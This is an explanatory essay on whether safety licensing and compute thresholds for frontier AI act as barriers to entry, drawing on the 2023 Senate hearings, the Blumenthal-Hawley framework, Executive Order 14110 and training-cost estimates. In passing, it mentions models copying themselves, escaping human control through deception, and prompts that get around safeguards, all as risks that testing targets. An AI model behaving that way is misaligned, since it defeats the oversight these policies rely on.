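# Safety licensing and compute thresholds as barriers to entry in frontier AI

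## What licenses, compute thresholds and barriers to entry are

Safety licensing and compute thresholds are two tools for controlling the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Under licensing, a company needs permission from a public authority before it trains or releases a model, and the authority can refuse or later withdraw it. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which legal duties apply to the developer. Legislators can use either tool alone or combine them by requiring licenses only for models above the threshold.

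Licenses and compute thresholds are both aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Supporters want to reduce catastrophic risk, which recent US texts define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Critics argue that expensive rules favor the leading companies, which can afford to comply when their challengers often can't. A single rule may both reduce risk and protect the leading companies, and how much it does of each depends on who has to comply, at what point, and who decides.

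### Counting training compute

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters by running large amounts of data through it. This requires multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is measured by counting them. Recent laws and proposals set thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros).

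A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, how long they ran, and the share of that speed they reached.

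The hardware method also turns operations into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the Nvidia H800 chip, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, utilization of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those values, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $120 million and $560 million, and a run of 10^25 costs a tenth of that. The number of operations is only a rough guide to cost. They assume lower utilization in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, so the same number of operations costs more there.

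Counting the compute used to train one model also leaves out most of the computing behind it. Companies run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Anyone who drafts a threshold has to specify which of this work counts toward it.

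Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does. Since a US executive order used it as a trigger in 2023, people have disputed whether it also tracks danger. A fixed threshold also matters for competition because more developers cross it every year. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

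### From publishing to asking permission

A threshold determines only who has duties. These duties range from posting a document on a website to waiting for an official's approval.

| Control | What the developer must do | Who can stop the model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Post a safety policy or test results for anyone to read | Nobody, though a false statement may bring a fine |
| Reporting duty | Tell a regulator about a training run, a test result or an accident | Nobody; the regulator learns of it and has no veto |
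| Audit | Let an outside assessor check its safety measures | Nobody directly, though a bad finding may lead to penalties |
| Emergency order | Nothing in advance | The government, after it finds a particular model dangerous |
| License to release | Get permission before others can use the model | The authority, before release or by withdrawing the license |
| License to train | Get permission before the training run begins | The authority, before the model exists |

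The largest step is from the emergency order to the license to release, because the default changes. A developer may go ahead under the four lighter controls unless an official intervenes, but under a license it must wait for an official's approval. If the agency has too few staff, developers can therefore still go ahead under a reporting regime but cannot under a licensing regime. A mixed form, such as a law that requires a report 90 days before release and lets the regulator object in that time, works much like a license that is granted automatically if the regulator does not respond. Some recent proposals would instead have governments license the auditors, known as independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess developers' safety measures.

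The table is ordered by power over a model, which is a poor guide to cost. For example, a yearly audit may cost a company more than an emergency order that is never issued.

The argument for the measures further down the table is that some harms can't be undone. An emergency order does little once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A license to release would come in time to prevent that, but too late if thieves took the parameters before release or if the developer's own use of the model caused the harm. Only a license to train, or strict security duties during training, would address those cases. But an official can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so a license to train has to judge the applicant's security, plans, staff and record, and established companies already have a record to show.

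### Two meanings of a barrier to entry

Economists use "barrier to entry" in two standard senses. In the 1950s, Joe Bain counted anything that lets established firms keep their prices above cost without drawing in newcomers. In the 1960s, George Stigler defined it more narrowly as a cost that newcomers have to bear but established firms did not.

Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on safety testing. This is not a barrier to entry under Stigler's test, because incumbents pay the same amount, but it may well be one under Bain's. A newcomer that expects to earn $15 million a year at current prices, before testing costs, will stay out, so the incumbents, who spread the $20 million over far larger sales, can keep their prices where they are.

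Suppose instead that the law charges each new applicant a one-time fee of $100,000 and exempts existing firms. The fee meets Stigler's definition but hardly meets Bain's, because $100,000 would not deter a company that can afford to train a large model. If the law also exempted existing firms from yearly testing costs, it would be a barrier in both senses.

Two people can agree about everything a licensing rule does and still disagree about whether it "creates a barrier", if one uses Bain's definition and the other uses Stigler's. Bain's is more useful for AI, since the usual complaint is that the same duties burden some firms more than others. Stigler's is better for identifying plain favoritism, such as an exemption for models already on the market.

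A regulatory moat is a barrier to entry that is created by rules and protects incumbents. The word "moat" caught on in AI after a Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023, claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, disagreed, and listed lobbying for favorable regulation among the ways leading companies could strengthen their position. They pointed out that the heads of Google and OpenAI had both recently asked for more regulation of AI. They also argued that the suggestions from OpenAI's researchers, whatever the intentions behind them, would be easier for established companies to meet. Regulation can create a moat even when the regulator acts in good faith.

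### The barrier that exists without any rule

Even without regulation, entering frontier AI is very expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's database, which puts the cost of training OpenAI's models at $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a later xAI model, cost about $490 million to train, whether calculated from chip rental prices or from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity.

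Epoch AI also found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, though it relies on a consultancy for its recent figures. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced about an eighteenfold rise. Growth may have slowed, or the data may omit the costliest recent models, since they cover only some of them.

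Most of these figures count only chips and energy for the final run. Epoch AI's breakdown for several leading models puts research staff at 29% to 49% of development costs. Company accounts give a fuller picture of the cost of competing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's share prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion it spent in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and much less to serving customers.

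This cost is a barrier to entry in Bain's sense but mostly not in Stigler's, because incumbents also pay it with each generation of models. The exceptions are inputs for which latecomers pay more. Vipra and Korinek argue that late entrants may face higher prices for scarce resources and will have to offer large raises to hire staff from the leaders. A newcomer may also have to rent its chips from a rival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and also compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

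Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition below the frontier. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research and development compute over a year, according to Denain and Wu. Such companies can learn which ideas work from the leaders' published research and released models, and so skip some of the experimentation. The evidence for that saving is thin. MiniMax put a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a firm that experiments less, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. A safety rule that covers companies of this size affects a market that new firms are actually entering, while a rule that applies only to much larger developers mostly affects firms that have already paid the cost of entry.

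### How a safety rule keeps firms out, or helps them in

The simplest barrier is the fixed cost of compliance. A hypothetical compliance bill of $20 million a year would take 20% of a developer's budget if that budget were $100 million, but 0.2% if it were $10 billion. As a share of compute spending alone, the same bill would be 14% for MiniMax, 9% for Z.ai and about 0.1% for Anthropic at its early 2026 pace. Vipra and Korinek argue that compliance burdens involve substantial fixed costs, which large companies can more easily afford.

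The burden of compliance costs depends heavily on where the threshold sits. In Denain and Wu's three companies, final training runs took 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending. If the same proportions hold, a developer that trains one model of 10^26 operations for $250 million, near the middle of the range worked out earlier, will have spent between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion on research and development compute altogether. A $20 million compliance bill would add 1% or 2% to that. At 10^25 operations, compute spending would be a tenth as large and the compliance bill would stay the same, adding roughly 8% to 18%. These are rough numbers from three companies and one type of chip, but they show how a tenfold change in a statute's threshold can affect entry.

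Licensing delays hurt startups more than established companies. A license that takes six months costs an established company some sales of its new model, but its older models keep earning money. A startup with one model and no other income has to pay for staff and chip rental for six months without revenue, which comes to $50 million on a budget of $100 million a year. The cost of a frontier training run also rises during the wait, by about 55% over six months if it grows by a factor of 2.4 each year.

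When the law requires AI to be "safe" without saying how to show it, officials have to use their discretion case by case. Companies that employ former officials and sit on the advisory committee have a better chance of influencing how the word is interpreted. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj list safety and governance procedures among six assets that help leading AI companies hold their position, along with others such as compute and private data. If a regulator models good practice on the leaders' own procedures, an advantage they already had becomes a condition of entry. Officials can also use their discretion to go after the largest company and leave the small ones alone.

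Uncertainty about licensing takes effect earlier than the other barriers, by deterring investors. If a backer expects $130 back for every $100 invested in a new developer, a one-in-four chance that the authority refuses a license after the developer has spent the money lowers the expected return to $97.50, and the backer doesn't invest. The developer never applies, so no refusal is recorded. An incumbent can take the same risk on one model because income from its other models covers the loss. A license to train reduces this problem somewhat because the decision comes before the largest expense.

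All four mechanisms weaken or reverse when the rule binds only the largest firms. A legislature can do this with a company-based trigger, which applies duties according to a firm's revenue or spending, or with tiering, which puts heavier duties on larger firms or more capable models. The entrant then avoids a cost that its established rivals bear, which is the opposite of a barrier in Stigler's sense. The advantage is modest if the cost is a fixed $20 million, which is small for a $10 billion company. It could be considerable if the rule delays the leaders' releases and gives others time to catch up.

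Such rules have their own weaknesses. A growing company bears the full cost of compliance as soon as it crosses the threshold, so it may stay just under it or sell itself to a larger firm that already complies. A trigger based on company size can also miss dangerous models. A startup with $2 billion from investors and no customers would fall outside any revenue test while training a model as powerful as the incumbents', but a compute threshold would cover it. The best evidence on how large these effects are in practice comes from industries with longer experience of approval rules and size cut-offs.

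### Two questions for every rule

Every proposal, order and law since 2023 should be assessed by asking what danger it would have stopped and whom it would have kept out.

To show that a rule would reduce danger, its supporters must explain how a particular model could cause a particular harm and how the rule would prevent it. For the rule to work, the model must fall above the threshold, the official must learn enough in time, and the law must let the official act. A duty to publish is designed not to give officials that power, although it may still change what a developer does when it knows outsiders will read what it publishes.

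Judging whether a licensing rule excludes competitors requires identifying actual or plausible firms and their budgets. "Small companies" is too vague a category, because most small AI companies never train a model with anywhere near 10^25 operations, so a threshold at that level would not reach them directly. The relevant firms are those that could afford the training run but might not survive the rule.

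Competition can itself affect safety. Vipra and Korinek observe that it may push developers to release products faster and spend less on safety research, so developers with fewer rivals might manage some risks better. But they also warn that if many industries rely on one model, its errors would appear in all of them at once.

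## The 2023 Senate proposals to license AI developers

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for artificial intelligence. The subcommittee's chairman was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush transcript of the hearing, published the same day.

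Altman asked for licensing in his opening statement and gave details when senators questioned him. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules, Altman first proposed a federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license from a developer that broke the rules. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself onto other computers, and audits by experts from outside the company and the agency. When Kennedy asked who could run the agency, Altman said he loved his current job and apparently offered to send recommendations, although the transcript attributes that offer to Kennedy.

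In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, whereas in his spoken testimony he paired licensing with testing. Registration is only a reporting duty, so OpenAI's written position was compatible with a much lighter rule than the one its chief executive described at the hearing.

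Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing would fall. Altman answered that training compute would be the easiest measure, but that the threshold would have to move up or down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as influence a person's behavior or beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and not for existing models.

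Altman wanted regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that a company like his "could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", and said startups, individual researchers and open-source projects should work under lighter rules. But the two thresholds he suggested would affect those groups differently. A compute threshold would exempt anyone who trains with less, whatever the model can do. A capability threshold would cover a startup whose efficient model can help design a pathogen, and developers near the threshold would have to run tests to learn whether they need a license. Altman said that a smaller model can still cause great harm, which is a reason to prefer a capability threshold but also why it would protect small companies less.

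Senator Cory Booker asked about the danger of concentration. Altman replied that few companies would be able to train frontier models because of the resources required. He said a small number is easier to watch, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. A regulator who agrees that fewer companies are easier to watch has less reason to object if licensing keeps the number small.

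Marcus supported licensing and in some respects wanted more of it. He proposed a cabinet-level agency, a safety review before wide release similar to drug approval, monitoring after release, and the power to recall products. To get a license, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, which qualified outside scientists would check. His main worry was release to about a hundred million people without external review; he was less worried about release to a million or ten million. A threshold based on number of users would favor entrants, since a new company starts with few, while an incumbent can reach a hundred million quickly by adding a model to products people already use. It would do little about a terrorist who needs only one copy. Marcus also warned of capture, in which regulation is only for show and the burden is so great that "only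 the big players can do it".

Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM wanted rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest, and none on the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on a new agency, she said she didn't think the country needed one, since existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. She worried that waiting for a new body would delay action on present harms. She allowed that some tools might need a license, and later, when Booker questioned her, agreed that she could imagine a nimble agency to monitor the technology. Her position also suited IBM, which sells to other businesses and has no consumer platform, so rules on uses would probably fall largely on its customers. Hirono saw a practical weakness in this approach, since models are hard to sort by use when people can write a joke or commit election fraud with the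 same one.

The senators were divided too. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license. Hawley said agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they are supposed to watch, and that he would rather let injured people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Blumenthal warned that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' scientists.

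### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework under which an independent oversight body would run a licensing regime and people harmed by AI would gain the right to sue developers. It also covered export controls, disclosure, and the protection of consumers and children. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

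The licensing regime would cover developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models like GPT-4, and also companies whose models serve risky purposes such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and accident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement power with state attorneys general. Its staff would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules intended to limit regulatory capture and staff movement between the regulator and industry.

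These conditions concern how a company works. The text does not set a level of danger at which the body must refuse a model, or specify whether a developer needs the license before training or before release. A developer with all four programs in place could have expected a license even for a model that tested badly, unless the eventual statute provided otherwise.

The proposal sets no compute threshold and does not exempt small firms. It names GPT-4 only as an example, so the licensing body would have had to decide which later models counted as sophisticated. Licensing by use would also cover companies far from the frontier. A ten-person firm selling face recognition software would need the same four programs as OpenAI, the kind of burden that Altman and Marcus had both warned against in May. The senators were using one license against both catastrophe from very capable models and abuse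 of ordinary ones, but the two dangers need different cut-offs.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was sympathetic to licensing. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But CSET pointed out that the harms developers must prevent had not yet been defined, and that licensing could not work properly until they were.

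Licensing came up at two more of the subcommittee's hearings that year. On 25 July it heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei said that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests, some run by third parties and government security experts, before the public could use them. Such a requirement amounts to licensing if a public authority judges the results. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of frontier models, lists Amodei with Altman and Marcus among the idea's public supporters. Russell asked for a regulatory agency and for systems that break its rules to be taken off the market. Bengio wanted limits on who has access to the most powerful systems.

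At the hearing on 12 September, days after the framework appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed licensing for advanced models in high-risk uses. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. In May Altman had argued nearly the opposite, that American power over the chip supply chain made international standards workable. A licensing authority has to be able to find unlicensed training, and if Dally was right, it often couldn't. Nvidia sells the chips and would lose business if governments used them as a control point. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said that transparency and ethical principles were half measures and asked for binding limits.

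### The argument for permission in advance

The senators mostly argued from comparisons with nuclear plants, cars and drugs, while Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued from the properties of the models themselves. The paper had authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as at universities and policy institutes. One of its lead authors, Anton Korinek, also warned in his work with Vipra, described above, that compliance costs favor large firms.

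They argue that a developer can't list a model's dangerous abilities in advance, because some appear abruptly as models grow and nobody can test for every task. Users discover more abilities after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and giving a model a search engine or calculator adds abilities without changing its parameters. Safeguards don't solve the problem, because people keep finding prompts that get around them.

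Copies of a trained model can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a language model, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. Rivals also reproduce results. DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Because running a trained model costs far less than training one, many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could have built it.

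The supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues describe can publicize a violation, impose fines or bar a company from the market, but only after the violation, and none of these penalties recovers copies of the model. A developer that doesn't know what its model can do also isn't weighing the fine against the harm. Economists who study liability add that a fine or lawsuit can't take more than a company owns. A firm with $500 million in assets loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so the penalty doesn't grow with the harm. This limit matters most for small firms, and it is the best safety argument against exempting startups from a license.

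The argument for requiring permission in advance is much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The company can withdraw such a model or change its safeguards in a day, so an emergency order might be enough if officials learn of the danger in time and can still stop the harm. Permission in advance is most needed when a developer plans to publish the model's parameters or can't protect them from theft.

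Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two licenses. A deployment license would let a developer release a model widely. The developer would have to show that it met set safety standards, and would keep the license only while it continued to meet them. They think this may be inadequate for models that could cause large-scale harm, because a model could be stolen before release or used inside the company, and some models may never be sold. A development license would address these cases by requiring, for instance, adequate security against theft and a risk assessment before a new training run. They cite as precedents the special certificate that owners of experimental aircraft in the US need to test them, and the requirement that most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

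*Certified Safe* proposes a licensing process modeled on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft types. A company planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first apply for authorization, submitting a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will develop, and agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and issue a document stating how the company may deploy the model. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for showing that a model meets them, that a company might use an unapproved model internally, and that a compute threshold may not separate safe models from dangerous ones.

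Anderljung and colleagues write that licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing existing models could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They wanted governments to limit the cost to new entrants with subsidies and support. They also warned that a licensing regime could centralize power in the licensed companies and that regulators who lack expertise are easier to capture. Altman's proposal to license future systems fits their criteria better than the senators' framework, which would have applied to GPT-4.

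### The objections, and a license for the largest models only

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say malicious groups would not apply for licenses, so the government would have to find unlicensed training by monitoring data centers. That works only while dangerous models need a great deal of computing, and the amount needed for any given capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. The hourly prices they quote imply a cost of $0.8 million to $2.3 million,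 so their estimate is at the low end, but many organizations could afford either sum.

The Falcon example is a weak objection to a license that starts at 10^26 operations. The model had 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb given earlier took 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about 1/400 of the threshold. On Denain and Wu's figures, a run above the threshold costs at least $120 million in chip rental. Few companies spend that much, and those that do need so many chips that suppliers can hardly overlook them. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that licensing only the most powerful models may be more feasible, but reply that it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied, and that it would gain a few years at most.

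Their "few years" is about right. A factor of 44 over seven years is 1.7 a year. If the operations needed to train a language model fell at that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^25 in a little over four years. *Certified Safe* describes algorithms as improving about as fast as training compute was growing, which was more than fourfold a year. At that rate, the same drop would take under two years.

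This leaves the authority with no good place to set the threshold. If it stays at 10^26, more companies will need a license every year, yet developers will soon be able to reach today's dangerous capability without one. If the authority raises the threshold to keep pace with the leading developers, new entrants won't need a license, but neither will developers of models as capable as the ones that prompted the requirement. If it lowers the threshold to keep covering that capability, it will have to license the small developers Altman had promised to leave alone.

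Supporters can answer that a delay is worth having. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. During the delay, companies that make DNA to order could start screening for dangerous sequences, and defenders could use the licensed models to strengthen their systems. This argument holds for dangers that people can build a defense against in a few years, but for others, licensing only the largest models just postpones the problem.

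Narayanan and Kapoor also object that licensing concentrates the industry. If thousands of apps ran on a few licensed models, one flaw would expose all of them, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's screening tool might face the same tool at every other employer. A few companies would also gain influence over what people may say and come to believe. The objection is weaker if only the largest models need a license, because training costs already limit how many companies build them and everyone below the threshold remains free to compete. How much weaker depends on how the authority treats the next company to reach the threshold. Refusing that company a license, or delaying it for a long time, would cause most of the harm that critics fear.

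Critics regard the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture in itself, and a license that covers only a few developers makes capture more likely. An agency with five or ten licensees, which employ many of the people able to judge such models, will tend to learn its job from them. The offer at the May hearing to recommend staff for the agency was probably well meant, but it shows how early this dependence can begin. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would help only if the agency could also pay for its own experts.

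Developers of open-weight models have the strongest objection to licensing. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023 that a model is a general-purpose tool like a computer, whose maker can't guarantee what people will do with it. He wrote that governments should therefore regulate uses, since reserving the strongest models for a few licensed companies would give those companies a dangerous amount of power. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, but they want developers to hold back potentially dangerous models until they can release them safely. They also want developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not open-sourcing it until that appears safe enough.

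Nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have downloaded. A license that requires developers to be able to withdraw their models therefore bans open release above the licensing threshold, even if the paperwork is light. Projects below the threshold would not be affected. Supporters of licensing have to defend this ban by showing that a particular model is too dangerous to publish. They also need a separate answer to Howard's worry about power, such as access for outside researchers.

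### From licensing to compulsory testing

The framework did not lead to a licensing law. The White House's October 2023 executive order relied on reporting requirements, and the industry's support for licensing faded. On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead. He asked instead for a single, light federal framework.

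In 2023 Sam Altman had also mentioned the risk of falling behind China, as one danger of a badly run licensing agency. By 2025 that risk outweighed everything else for him. By his earlier reasoning, the case for a license should have grown stronger, because he had wanted one for systems more capable than GPT-4, and those had started to arrive. Critics who saw the 2023 proposal as an attempt to build a regulatory moat can cite his reversal on licensing as evidence that he was never serious, but a company that wanted a moat had more rivals to keep out in 2025 than in 2023. Self-interest could explain either position, since a license hinders challengers and also delays the leader's own releases, and neither position is evidence of what a license would do.

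Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and trained parameters. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would gather evidence on the likelihood of serious incidents, including people losing control of a system or an adversary turning one into a weapon.

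The bill does not create a license, because the department could not block a release over a bad test result. A developer must submit to testing and supply information, but its system does not have to pass. The bill is still stricter than an ordinary reporting duty, because a developer that won't cooperate can't lawfully release its model. In practice it could come closer to a license, since officials would decide what to ask for, and a developer that released its model while still disputing with them whether it had complied would do so at its own risk.

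The threshold would keep nearly all small companies outside the bill without any exemption for them. The minimum fine would burden some covered companies far more than others. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was about $108 million a day, so the minimum fine of $1 million a day would add roughly 1%. Over 141 days, the same fine would equal MiniMax's yearly research and development compute budget. A leading developer might accept the minimum fine to release a model early, though a court could set a higher one. Handing over trained parameters also creates a safety risk, because thieves could then steal them from a second location.

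The bill would also require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within about a year. The department would have to consider options as drastic as nationalization for managing AI that exceeds human abilities, and the plan could recommend licenses.

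## The 2023 US executive order and training compute as a trigger

On 30 October 2023, less than two months after the Blumenthal-Hawley framework appeared, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the federal government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. It did not require a license, so companies could train and release those models without waiting for approval. The order created the world's first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI.

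### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from reaching these abilities.

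Nobody can apply a definition like that to a model that is still in training. The order therefore included numerical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The right-hand column below applies Denain and Wu's figures for the Nvidia H800 chip to each threshold.

| What the threshold covered | Threshold | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | $120 million to $560 million in chip rental |
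| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | $120,000 to $560,000 in chip rental |
| Computing clusters in a single data center with fast internal networks | Top speed of 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 chips |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A university laboratory or a young biotechnology company could afford to cross it. The cluster threshold applied to anyone who owned enough chips, including a cloud company that trained no models. Such a cluster would take under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at top speed, and one to two and a half months at the 15% to 35% utilization that Denain and Wu assume.

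Model developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the trained parameters and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what they had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

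Under that interim arrangement, developers had to report only the tests they had conducted. A company that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had nothing to report, so the order gave careless developers no incentive to test. Biden also told the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI, which might eventually have filled the gap.

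If a developer had reported that its new model gave real help to amateurs working on a pathogen, section 4.2 would not have let the Commerce Department delay the release, set conditions on it or order a withdrawal. Officials could have warned other agencies, started work on defenses or pressed the company in private, but the order left the decision to release with the developer.

Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report to the government any foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. On paper, the order favored competition. Its statement of principles called for action against dominant firms that use chips, computing power, cloud storage or data to disadvantage rivals.

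### The legal basis

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industrial production during the Korean War. The act lets a president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the reporting, explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the strongest models, whether those models were reliable enough for defense work, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use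 such models to develop weapons.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history. Presidents have mostly used the act to get physical goods made or delivered in a crisis, as Trump did when he ordered companies to produce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra thought that collecting information about a speculative future threat had little to do with boosting production or stockpiling, and she doubted that the order would survive in court. But she conceded that the act's information clause was a plausible legal basis for the order's disclosure requirements.

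That concession matters more than the general objection. Mehra quoted passages about fraud, discrimination and labeling AI-generated content to show that the reporting served purposes unrelated to defense. Those passages come from the order's opening statement of purpose and principles, while the reporting section refers to national defense and critical infrastructure. A court might still have found the connection to defense too remote, but the case against the reports was weaker than the case against using the act for AI policy in general.

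The choice of statute also helps explain why the order required reports rather than licenses. The act's power to obtain information doesn't include a power to forbid a product. Its other main tools, as Mehra describes them, let a president put defense contracts first, pay for more production and block foreign investment. None of them is an obvious basis for licensing an American company's model, so a president who wanted to require licenses would probably have had to ask Congress.

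### Who reported, and how the order ended

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The White House announced the new requirement that month, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). BIS did not name the recipients in its proposed rule, but it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies". It added that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold.

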